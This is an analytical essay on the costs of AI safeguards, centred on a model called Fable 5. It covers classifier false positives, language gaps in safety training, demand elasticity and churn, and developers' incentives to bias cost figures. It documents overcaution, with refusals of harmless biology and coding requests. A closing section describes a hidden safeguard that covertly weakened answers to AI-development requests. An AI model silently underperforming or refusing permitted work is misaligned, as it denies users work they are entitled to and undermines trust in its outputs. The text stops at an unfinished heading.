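Suppose that 1,000 people each use a model for 20 sessions a month, and that a safeguard interrupts 4 percent of the 20,000 sessions, or 800. If the interruptions are spread evenly, each person has at most one a month, which is a nuisance. But the safeguard could instead interrupt every session of 40 people and none of the other 960 people's sessions.

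Fable 5 at launch was probably closer to the second pattern, since Anthropic had chosen to send most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, found that Fable refused every query, even "hello", and suspected that this was because the chat history included biological topics, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Another user posted a screenshot in which Fable declined the request "Tell me about mitochondria." The average of under 5 percent did not show how often a working biologist would be affected. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 percent when testers counted refusals as failures.

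The August update helped some of these people much more than others. It let through everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, biology lessons, and more of the clinical work that healthcare professionals do, but requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. The remaining fallbacks became more concentrated among professionals. The average rate of biology fallbacks could therefore fall steeply with little or no improvement for the users who lose the most, such as virologists.

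False-positive figures may also leave out part of this loss, depending on how a false positive is defined. The September system card defines it as a use that the classifier is not intended to block. Anthropic intends to block dual-use requests from everyone without special access, so blocking a vaccine researcher who lacks that access and asks how to grow a pathogen counts as correct, even if the research is legitimate. An estimate of the alignment tax should still include that block, because the researcher's harmless request failed.

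Security work has the same difficulty, and it is also part of ordinary programming. Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran quoted in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), said that a request to write secure code led to a downgrade because Fable misclassified it as cybersecurity work. Other developers reported that Fable switched to Opus when asked to scan source code for unused lines. Developers who wrote low-level software in C, C++ and Rust seemed to be affected most, perhaps because words such as "unsafe" and "hook" are common in that kind of programming, while a web designer at the same company might never trigger the safeguard.

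Trusted access can also lower Fable's average trigger rate without any change to its classifiers. When a vetted biologist or security engineer moves from Fable to Mythos, Fable's statistics no longer include one of the users most likely to trigger the classifiers. The move helps that person but not a similar researcher who is still waiting for approval. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so a researcher's access also depended on where they worked.

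### Differences between languages

The loss from safety training can also depend on the language a person writes in. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open-weight models with counterparts that lacked the safety behaviour. They used harmless prompts that sound sensitive, written in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. An AI judge chose the more helpful answer from each pair, and the researchers measured the loss in each language as the share of pairs won by the unrestricted counterpart.

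The models lost more usefulness in most of the other languages than in English. The gap was wider for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 than for Llama 3.3, and it generally grew for languages with less text available for training. Speakers of these languages often got less protection against harmful answers as well. Chinese was a partial exception, with nearly the same gain in safety as English, but most of the models still lost more usefulness in Chinese.

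Qwen3's restrictions appeared to interfere little in some languages. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety training that failed to take effect outside English, which left users more exposed to harmful answers.

A log of blocked requests would miss many of the losses. Refusals explained most of the loss on the prompts closest to the limit of what is allowed. On the other two sets of prompts, the restricted and unrestricted versions usually refused about equally often, yet the judge still found differences in helpfulness. The better answers were typically more complete or gave more usable advice, but a Korean speaker who received a weaker answer would have no way of knowing that a better one was possible.

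The study doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts likely to set off safety behaviour. It also used only 300 prompts per language for each model. A share near 50 percent therefore has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between two languages could be chance. The overall pattern across models is more convincing than any single comparison. The study covers safety training in general, not classifiers like Fable's, but a classifier could plausibly have the same weakness if its training examples were mostly in English. Any developer that logs triggers could check by breaking them down by language.

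### How much weight to give complaints

Complaints are most useful for finding kinds of failure the developer hadn't thought to test for. To follow up on Suiche's complaint, a developer could compare two versions of a coding request, one with the word "secure" and one without. For Unutmaz's, they could send "hello" from an account with biological chat history and then from a new account. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes reports from some users of sessions that stopped mid-task, which single-question tests would miss.

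Users' descriptions of what happened are more trustworthy than their explanations of why. To Suiche, the safeguard seemed to look for keywords, but Anthropic describes classifiers trained on examples of permitted and forbidden content. Both could be partly right, since a trained classifier may rely too heavily on particular words. An outsider who sees only that a request failed can't tell such a classifier from a keyword filter without trying many variations of the request.

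Complaints are a very poor measure of how often restrictions interfere. A screenshot of one refusal could come from one failure in ten similar requests or one in a million, and people rarely post screenshots of normal answers. Users also complain most about what offends them most, which may affect very few people. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the immediate outcry over the hidden safeguard on frontier AI development, which Anthropic expected to affect only about 0.03 percent of traffic. The anger was reasonable, but its volume was little indication of how many people would have received a worse answer.

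The same safeguard illustrates the opposite error, in which complaints miss people who were affected. If Anthropic had never disclosed it, those people would have had nothing definite to report. Complaints also miss people whose supplier uses Fable through the API, because they see only a product that has stopped working and will probably blame the supplier. A scientist who gives up on the model after a week of refusals may not complain to anyone.

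Individual examples also go out of date quickly. Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after launch and received a downgrade, but the same question got a normal answer by the time the article came out. Someone collecting complaints in August would have found many such outdated examples, along with new ones from programmers whom the July classifier had started to interrupt. A useful complaint record would therefore include the date, the exact request and the product, and a tester would repeat each request after every update.

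### Fewer blocks and missed dangers

A developer can reduce interruptions by making a classifier better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, or by letting more requests through without any gain in accuracy. The number of blocks alone doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose a model receives 100,000 biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A broad classifier blocks 20,000 of them, including 98 dangerous ones. A narrower one blocks 3,000, which is 85 percent fewer. If it still catches 98 dangerous requests, users face far fewer interruptions with no loss of safety. But if it catches only 60, another 38 dangerous requests get through, and the developer can still report an 85 percent reduction in blocks.

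Anthropic says it verified in August that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement does not give the share of dangerous requests that the classifier misses. Help Net Security reports that, according to the company, Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those in 5.1. Robustness usually refers to withstanding deliberate attempts to get around a safeguard, so this claim doesn't show how many plainly worded dangerous requests get through.

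Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls the safety margin. A wider margin makes it less likely that a dangerous request gets through, and Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards wider than in any earlier launch. In June it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it adapted the classifiers to new threats.

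More interruptions don't necessarily make a model much safer. Anthropic reports that the July classifier blocks the bypass that led to the June suspension in over 99 percent of cases, but it also says weaker models could already do what the bypass allowed.

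## Prices, demand and customers who leave

Prices can show how much customers mind blocked requests, which a count of those requests doesn't. Suppose a developer sold restricted and unrestricted versions of a model side by side, and lowered the price of the restricted one until a customer no longer cared which to buy. If that took a discount of 10 percent, the restriction would cost this customer about 10 percent of the price. Developers rarely sell both versions openly, so analysts usually have to measure how far demand falls after a restriction is introduced, then calculate what price rise would have reduced demand by the same amount.

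### Turning lost demand into a price

The calculation needs the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. If demand falls by q percent after a restriction and the elasticity is ε, the equivalent price rise is

r = q / |ε|

At a price elasticity of −1, a restriction that cuts demand by 2 percent lowers demand as much as a 2 percent price rise would, which is $1 on Fable's list price of $50 per million output tokens.

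Demand for a single model with close substitutes should be much more elastic, because customers can get nearly the same thing elsewhere. If the elasticity were −5, the same 2 percent fall in demand would be equivalent to a price rise of only 0.4 percent, or 20 cents. Customers who can switch easily will leave over a small annoyance, so their leaving is evidence of only a small loss to each. But the developer loses more sales from the same restriction when it has close competitors. A restriction that bothers customers as much as a 2 percent price rise reduces sales by 2 percent at an elasticity of −1 and by 10 percent at −5.

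Capability restrictions usually affect some customers more than others, but the formula assumes they affect everyone about equally, as a price rise would. Suppose customers spend $100 million a year on a model, and the ones who leave are security researchers who had spent $2 million. At an elasticity of −1, the formula gives a total customer loss of about 2 percent of spending, or $2 million a year. But if the researchers valued the model at three times what they paid and found no replacement, a 2 percent discount would not have kept any of them, and they alone lost $4 million a year.

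### Estimates of demand

Most public estimates of elasticity come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one interface. It publishes each model's price and how many tokens the model processes. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined this data with company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. To estimate elasticity, they used only OpenRouter data on open-weight models, because several companies host the same open model at different prices, and comparing those hosts holds model quality fixed.

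The estimated elasticity depends heavily on whether the team controlled for the model. When they controlled only for the date and for features such as speed, it was −0.55. Better models cost more and attract more use, which hides some of the response to price. Controlling for the model changed the estimate to −1.08. Also controlling for lasting differences between hosts and for daily changes in each model's popularity gave a final estimate of −1.11, with a confidence interval from about −0.7 to −1.5.

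This is surprisingly low for companies selling access to the same weights. Hosts differ in speed, reliability and data policies, and many customers may choose one and not compare them again. OpenRouter's software also chooses hosts for some customers, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from an algorithm. Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity of demand for AI models as a whole to be substantially smaller, since customers who switch hosts are still using the model.

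The estimate also covers only short-run responses. A company may take months to rebuild a product around a cheaper model, and Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that sustained price cuts could raise use far more than daily fluctuations do. Converting a drop in demand into an equivalent price rise therefore requires an elasticity measured over the same period. Suppose the elasticity is −1.1 over a few days and −3 over a year, and a restriction reduces demand by 6 percent over a year. Dividing by the long-run elasticity gives an equivalent price rise of 2 percent. Dividing by the short-run elasticity gives 5.5 percent, nearly three times the correct figure.

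In the New York University thesis *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) tried to include closed models, using weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026. Closed models' prices hardly change, and changes in a model's own price over time made up only 0.02 percent of the price variation in the data. Lisk therefore grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers and estimated demand for the 20 resulting groups. This raised the share to 23 percent, but a group's average price can fall simply because customers switch to a cheaper model within it.

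Lisk's main estimate of the elasticity is −0.78. It assumes that the whole market, whose size nobody can observe, is twice the usage seen on OpenRouter. If the market is 1.5 times that usage, the elasticity becomes −1.10. If it is three times that usage, the model breaks down and implies that higher prices increase demand.

An elasticity of −0.78 would mean a company could raise its price, sell less and still take in more money. Lisk suggests that AI companies may keep prices low to attract customers who will later find it costly to switch. That is plausible, but the estimate could also understate how strongly customers respond to price.

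### Where customers go

A developer's losses depend on where its departing customers go. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily usage on OpenRouter around three model launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell as the new model replaced it, while usage of the leading rival models showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also grew quickly, but no comparable model lost usage as it did, which suggests it brought in new work. Neither launch was an experiment, so a large app joining OpenRouter in the same week could have produced a similar pattern.

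If the Claude pattern applies to restrictions, many customers who are unhappy with Fable would move to Opus before trying another company. Opus costs half as much per output token, so Anthropic would keep about half the revenue from the same amount of output. But the pattern comes from customers upgrading to a better model. A customer whose request Fable has just passed to Opus already knows Opus is available, and may be looking for something else.

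Lisk's results suggest that open and closed models are poor substitutes for each other. When the price of one group of models rose by 1 percent, demand for another group of the same kind (open or closed) rose by 0.126 percent on average, but demand for a group of the other kind rose by only 0.008 percent. Customers who want to escape a restriction may behave differently from those who want a lower price, because an open model is one of the few products whose safeguards they can remove.

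Using several models at once should make leaving easier. Fradkin found that the coding apps Cline and Roo Code each sent work to a mixture of models, although each app's users may individually stick to one. Company records show less mixing. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still gave over 90 percent of their work to a single model. A company that already has a second model connected can send it the requests that the first one blocks without cancelling anything, so the first model's developer would see a small drop in usage but no lost customer.

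### The GPT-5.6 sale

A sale in the summer of 2026 gives a rough idea of the price elasticity of demand for individual closed models. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that two OpenAI models, the mid-range Terra and the small, cheap Luna, sold at half price on the marketplace from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut its own list prices by 20 percent for Terra and 80 percent for Luna, so for most of the sale Terra cost 40 percent of its original price and Luna 10 percent. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for the larger Sol, which stayed at full price.

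For changes this large, the elasticity is the ratio of the logarithms:

Terra: ln 5.6 / ln 0.4 ≈ −1.9

Luna: ln 13.8 / ln 0.1 ≈ −1.1

These figures are much smaller in magnitude than the −5 in the earlier example. They may still be too large, because all three models had launched on 9 July and usage of a new model tends to grow anyway. The price of both models doubled when the sale ended, yet their combined daily usage over the next six days was 38 percent higher than during the sale. OpenRouter attributes the higher volume mostly to a few very large users, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the price increase raised demand. Similar growth could easily hide the effect of a restriction too.

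OpenRouter also tried to separate new demand from switching. Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on the marketplace rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent. Other companies' share fell by 5.3 percentage points and that of OpenAI's other models by 1.9, so OpenRouter concluded that about three-quarters of the gain came from competitors.

That conclusion doesn't follow from shares alone. Suppose customers use 93 tokens a day from rival companies, 6 from OpenAI's other models and 1 from Terra and Luna. If Terra and Luna rise to 8 and nothing else changes, the total grows from 100 to 107 and the rivals' share falls from 93 to 87 percent, even though customers use their models as much as before. OpenRouter's own figures show that usage of most other companies' models rose during the sale, though Anthropic's did not. Much of the growth was therefore probably new work, such as sorting documents that were not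 worth processing at the old price. To measure switching, OpenRouter would have to check whether customers who took up Terra or Luna cut back on other models more than similar customers who didn't.

The distinction matters for restrictions because new low-value work is lost as easily as it is gained. Of more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the sale, only about 32 percent used either model in the following six days. A restriction that drove away the other 68 percent would sharply reduce a developer's customer count, but most of them had managed without the models a month earlier.

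The table converts a 2 percent fall in demand into a price rise using each estimate.

| Whose demand | Elasticity | Equivalent price rise |
|---|---|---|
| One tier of a company's models, larger assumed market | −0.78 | 2.6% |
| One tier of a company's models, smaller assumed market | −1.10 | 1.8% |
| One host of an open model | −1.11 | 1.8% |
| Luna during the sale | −1.1 | 1.8% |
| Terra during the sale | −1.9 | 1.1% |
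| A model with close substitutes (invented) | −5 | 0.4% |

None of these elasticities describes Fable, whose base price has not changed since its launch. They also come from a marketplace whose customers are mostly app developers and start-ups, who may be able to switch models by changing one line of code. A bank with a year-long contract would probably respond less to a price change.

### Why list prices reveal no premium

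Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the same list price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The two look like the pair of products that the discount method needs, but their list prices show no premium for having fewer restrictions.

Customers may still value the missing abilities, because Anthropic decides who may buy Mythos. A security firm willing to pay $200 per million tokens for Mythos pays $50 if Anthropic approves it and can't buy it otherwise. Approved organisations can choose freely between Mythos and Fable. If one of them gives Mythos to its security team and Fable to everyone else, it presumably sees some benefit in the restrictions or wants to avoid the extra controls that come with Mythos.

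Another approach is to compare prices across many models and estimate what buyers pay for each feature. Demirer and colleagues found that each additional point on an index of benchmark scores is associated with a price about 4 percent higher. At that rate, a restriction that lowered a model's score by half a point would be equivalent to a price cut of about 2 percent. But open-weight models cost 87 percent less than closed ones with the same score, so the index leaves out much of what determines price. The index also gives every lost point the same weight, as a benchmark delta does.

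### Natural experiments with Fable

Analysts can compare demand before and after a developer changes a restriction. For Fable, this comparison is hard to interpret because other things usually changed along with the restrictions.

When Fable launched on 9 June 2026, customers got a stronger model with stricter safeguards, a higher price than Opus and the 30-day data-retention rule. Subscribers could use Fable at no extra cost until 22 June, after which Anthropic planned to charge them separately. A customer who stayed with Opus might have been avoiding the safeguards, the price or the retention rule. Price clearly mattered to some. In model shares that Willison (2026) published in August, Opus 4.8 had 28 percent and Fable 5 had 8 percent, and Willison attributed Fable's lower popularity to its cost.

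The suspension from 12 June to 1 July seems a cleaner case because Fable disappeared overnight while Anthropic's other models stayed available, as Willison (2026) noted. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked the effect on OpenRouter by counting the tokens that customers sent to each company's models.

| Week in June | Anthropic's share | GLM's share | All tokens (trillions) | Anthropic's tokens (trillions) |
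|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 24 | 4.6 |
| 9–15 | 20.7% | 0% | 29 | 6.0 |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 32 | 5.7 |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 32 | 5.6 |

The analysis concludes that Anthropic lost 3.1 points of share, mostly to GLM, a family of Chinese open-weight models. But its baseline is the week of Fable's launch, when many people were trying the new model. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 points and its token count rose by more than a fifth, even without Fable.

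The timing also points to another cause. GLM's traffic jumped on 16 June, when its developer announced a new version at about a tenth of Fable's price. It had stayed below its usual level from 13 to 15 June, although it should have risen as soon as the suspension began if frustrated Fable users were moving to GLM. Chinese open models had also been growing quickly on the marketplace since March, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026). The suspension may have sent some customers to GLM, but these figures can't separate them from people who would have tried a cheap new model anyway.

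Even a perfect measurement of the suspension's effects would not give the cost of a capability restriction, because the suspension removed all of Fable, including the coding and writing that the safeguards allow. It also came after only three days of general use, before many companies could have built anything on the model. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) kept its median forecast of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion. It lowered its pessimistic estimate of the company's market value from $750 billion to $627 billion, mainly because investors had learned that the government could switch off the company's best model. A forecast is weaker evidence than sales, but this one shows why a fall in a company's value after a suspension would be a poor measure of what its customers had lost.

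Several things changed at once again when Fable returned in July. It had a stricter cybersecurity classifier, and *Quantitative Analysis* also lists a weekly usage cap and a move to paid credits after 7 July. Version 5.1 in September changed almost everything in the opposite direction. Axios reported fewer interventions, a better model, a 75 percent cut in the price of reusing text the model had already processed, and new privacy terms for businesses. If sales rose that month, the looser safeguards might explain all of the increase or hardly any of it.

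The narrower biology classifier of 7 August allows a better comparison because it affected some customers much more than others. Anthropic could compare spending by life-science companies with spending by law firms, before and after that date. Both groups paid the same prices for the same model, so a rise among the life-science companies alone would be good evidence that the old classifier had held back their spending. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published such a comparison, which would still miss companies that left in June and never checked again.

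### Tighter safeguards at a competitor

In September, while Anthropic was loosening its safeguards, OpenAI moved in the other direction. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI warned that safeguards on its new model, Astra, might mistake legitimate work for cyber misuse or unauthorised behaviour and slow, pause or stop a customer's task. If restrictions were the main influence on sales, Anthropic should have gained customers from OpenAI.

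The available evidence points weakly the other way. Anthropic's revenue grew by just under half in the third quarter, which was slow by its own standards. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company struggled relative to OpenAI. His explanations are Fable's data-retention rule, customers' dislike of several Opus models, the quality of Astra, and possibly a seasonal dip. The retention rule is part of Anthropic's safety system, so any sales lost because of it count toward the alignment tax. But a quarterly total can't show how much each factor contributed, and most of the quarter had passed before either company made its September changes. Customers may accept more interruptions from a model they find impressive.

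### What churn figures hide

Churn, the share of customers who leave in a given period, is very high for individual models. Tunguz (2025) reports from OpenRouter data that most models lose 60 to 70 percent of their users within a month, though Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 40 to 50 percent. Many departing users are only trying a model out or moving to its successor, so a restriction that drove away another 1 percent would be almost impossible to detect without the kind of randomised test described earlier.

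Companies prefer to report figures that include growth, which can hide the revenue lost when customers leave. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900 percent. For every $100 a group of customers spent a year earlier, the group now spends about $900, after subtracting losses from those who left or cut back. If ten customers each spent $10, and one left over a restriction while the other nine increased their spending to $100 each, retention would be 900 percent. It would have been 1,000 percent if the tenth had stayed and grown like the others, so the restriction would have reduced potential revenue by a tenth.

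A few large buyers can also distort revenue totals. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, an average of 5 percent each. If one of them moved half its work elsewhere, revenue would fall by about 2.5 percent, and outsiders might attribute the fall to a safeguard that changed that month. Most customers pay according to use, so a customer could do this without counting as churn.

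Another weakness of token shares is that they count cheap tokens as much as expensive ones. Tunguz (2026) calculates that 84 percent of tokens on OpenRouter go to models below the state of the art, and that the six most used of these cost 2.5 percent as much as Fable 5. If all the tokens in that 84 percent were that cheap and the other 16 percent cost as much as Fable 5's, the 16 percent would account for 88 percent of spending. A restriction could therefore cost a frontier model much of its revenue with little change in the token rankings.

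### Can restraint attract customers?

Some customers might prefer a restricted model. A company that lets an AI agent work unattended could be liable if the agent broke into someone else's system, and might pay extra for a model that can't. The extra revenue would count as a negative alignment tax for the developer. There is little market evidence of this so far, partly because the most restricted models have also been among the most capable, so it is hard to tell whether buyers wanted the restrictions or the capability.

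Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-known case of restraint with commercial consequences, and the documented consequences are losses. Anthropic objected to contract terms that would have allowed the military to use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reports that the government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which limits the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors. Anthropic sought to restrict permitted uses rather than the model's abilities. The lost sales also resulted from a government decision, so they can't be used to estimate how other customers value restraint. To find out whether the dispute won Anthropic any business, researchers would need to compare its sign-ups before and after the dispute with those at a rival, and allow for the publicity that any such dispute brings.

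### Lost revenue and lost value

A developer could know exactly how much revenue it lost because of a restriction and still not know how much society lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer pays $100,000 a year for a model that is worth $150,000 to the customer and costs the developer $60,000 to run. The customer gains $50,000 and the developer earns $40,000, a combined gain of $90,000. The developer then adds a restriction.

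| What the customer does | Developer's lost revenue | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to a rival whose product is worth $140,000 to it, at the same price and running cost | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Stays, though the product is now worth only $138,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| Stops using AI for this work | $100,000 | $90,000 |

When the first customer switches, society loses only the difference in quality between the two products. The second customer stays and puts up with a worse product, so the developer loses nothing, but society loses slightly more than it did when the first customer switched. Lost revenue can therefore greatly overstate the harm when customers switch and miss it entirely when they stay.

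The third customer causes the same loss of revenue as the first but nine times the loss to society. Sales records show only that both have stopped paying. Exit surveys or data from a marketplace such as OpenRouter, which serves many rival models, could help distinguish them. The third case may be more common for the most tightly restricted work, since a biologist who can't use Fable may find that other leading models block the same request.

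Revenue is an even worse guide when a developer has more demand than its computing power can serve. Anthropic planned to take Fable out of its subscription plans in late June until it had enough capacity to include the model permanently. If a biologist leaves at such a time, the computing power they used can go to a programmer who was waiting for it. Anthropic's revenue stays the same, but society loses the difference in value between the biologist's work and the programmer's.

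The table also leaves out harm to third parties. If the customer who stops is a criminal looking for exploits, the lost $100,000 is a sign that the restriction worked.

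## Why developers' own cost figures may be biased

Anthropic supplied nearly all the published figures on how Fable's restrictions affect users, including the paired benchmark scores, the trigger rates and the reported drops in false positives. It also sells the model, decides what to restrict and argues publicly about which laws AI companies should face. Each role gives it a reason to prefer higher or lower figures, and some errors would arise even if it had no preference.

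### Incentives in both directions

A developer benefits from a high cost figure when it wants to avoid a rule or relax a promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped its safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author led the drafting of the new policy, says some of the old requirements were also distorting the company's safety work. Both claims may be true, but an outsider can't check the first because the cost of keeping the pledge depends on what competitors would have done during a pause that never happened.

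A high figure can also make a company look principled. In 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by entities in China and other countries it considers adversarial. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* cites an executive who told the Financial Times that this could reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.6 billion, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4 percent. The company presented the loss as a way to press for stronger export controls, and a larger figure would have served that purpose better. But investors would have preferred a smaller one, so it is hard to guess in which direction this estimate is biased.

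The simplest reason for a developer to understate the effect of restrictions on users is that it is selling the restricted product. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic reported that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback, alongside comments it had selected from customers with early access. A low figure also helps a developer defend its safety policy, since few people will object to a safeguard that hardly seems to inconvenience users.

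A company can have incentives to both understate and overstate the effects of its classifiers. It might tell customers that the classifiers hardly affect them while telling legislators that mandatory classifiers would be ruinous. Readers can sometimes detect this by comparing the figures the company gave each audience.

Selective reporting can bias a figure even when the developer makes every measurement honestly. Suppose a restriction lowers performance by 3 points, and the developer measures this in five reasonable ways, each with an independent standard error of 1 point. On average, the smallest of the five results will be about 1.8 and the largest about 4.2. The developer can therefore more than double the apparent loss by publishing the largest result instead of the smallest. It can also shift the figure through its choice of scoring rule, as described earlier.

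### Biases that need no intent

Developers mostly measure the restrictions they can switch off, such as classifiers, so the total of their published losses leaves out much of the effect of training-time restrictions.

A developer's reported refusal rate can also leave out harmless requests blocked by separate classifiers. In the June system card, Anthropic reports that the new model very rarely refused harmless requests in tests on subjects such as self-harm, bias and its usage policy. The same document says that Anthropic prioritized the robustness and coverage of Fable's new classifiers over their precision in order to launch sooner, and would improve precision later. The tests cover the model's own answers, while the classifiers are separate and cover subjects such as biology. Someone who read only the test results might therefore think that Fable rarely turned away harmless work of any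 kind.

A restriction can look milder in a developer's figures when the users it blocks most often leave. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 requests a month, and a classifier blocks half the requests from 100 biologists and 1 percent of those from everyone else. The overall block rate is 5.9 percent. If 80 of the biologists cancel, the rate the developer measures falls by nearly two-thirds, to 2.1 percent, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

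These three errors make the measured cost too low, but others raise it. A developer that counts every intervention as lost work overlooks the requests that the fallback model answers well. A forecast made before launch also omits the cost reductions that users and engineers will later achieve.

### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the safeguard that it first hid from users, and it gave a figure for it that nobody outside the company could check. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording from the 319-page system card. Anthropic had added safeguards against requests to help develop frontier language models, for example by building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. When one was triggered, Fable would still answer, but less effectively than it could have. The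 methods included changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity and loading a small set of extra weights.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. In the original passage, also quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic promised "minimal behavioral impact on the model" apart from intentionally making it less effective at developing frontier models.

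Although both percentages are small, the safeguard may have affected a large share of some organisations' requests. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1 percent of organisations, and they used Fable as much as the average customer, the safeguard would have weakened Fable on 30 percent of their requests. AI developers probably use it far more than average. At ten times the average use, the share would be 3 percent. In both cases, the safeguard would have affected these organisations' requests at least a hundred times as often as the headline figure suggests.

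**Anthropic's reasons.** Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers that might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it said it was still unsure how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. It argued that enforcing this ban technically would avoid helping the companies most willing to break it.

When Anthropic reversed the policy, it explained why it had kept the safeguard hidden, and Willison (2026) reproduces the explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. According to the company, a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and making it robust takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which would have let Anthropic launch quickly with very few false positives. The hidden safeguard was therefore the better option when judged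 by the number of harmless requests affected.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for biology and cybersecurity. He called the release a mixture of reasonable safety policies and "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics" in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (Interconnects). *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports similar reactions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research.

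Anthropic uses the phrase "competitive use safeguards" in the heading of a later section of the card. This is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because the safety argument also concerns competitors. Whatever the motive, the restriction could benefit Anthropic commercially, which affects how to read its cost estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users lose $5 million of value, Anthropic loses $1 million of sales, and the restriction prevents a rival from taking another $3 million. Anthropic gains $2 million overall, so it has little financial reason to find out how much its users lost.

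The day after the launch, Goldman reported that Anthropic had reversed its decision and would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson said, warning that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as they did for biology. In a note added to Interconnects on 11 June, Lambert credited Anthropic with changing course quickly but felt that this did not fully restore the lost trust.

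Anthropic revised the system card the same day and recorded the change in a log at the front. The new passage states that the classifiers should not affect "the vast majority of AI development or research". Anthropic removed the percentage, although it expected visible safeguards to stop more harmless requests. An updated estimate would have been more useful than the first, because users could now have compared it with the fallbacks they saw.

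### Why users cannot check a hidden restriction

A user who gets a poor answer from a model with hidden limits can't tell whether a safeguard weakened it or the model made a mistake. Futurism reported that, at the launch, the research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable's filters were already affecting its work on GPU inference (running trained models on graphics chips). That work could fall under chip design, one of the areas Anthropic had named, or a different safeguard may have affected it.

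A user who suspects a hidden safeguard would have difficulty testing for it. Suppose the safeguard cuts the success rate on some kind of work from 70 to 60 percent. By the rule used earlier to size A/B tests, detecting this takes about 360 tasks on the restricted model and another 360 on the same model without the safeguard. Few outsiders could get the second model. Comparing Fable's results on AI research and ordinary programming wouldn't work either, because the two kinds of task differ in difficulty.

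Hiding a safeguard also keeps users from reporting its mistakes. When a visible classifier blocks a question about mitochondria, the user can post a screenshot and an engineer can fix the problem. A hidden safeguard with the same fault would make biology answers slightly worse without prompting any reports, so the developer would have only its own tests to support its belief that the safeguard causes very few false positives.

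None of this means the 0.03 percent figure was wrong. Anthropic published the policy when it could have kept it quiet, which is some evidence of good faith. But a tenfold error would probably have gone unnoticed.

### Forecast and actual costs in other industries

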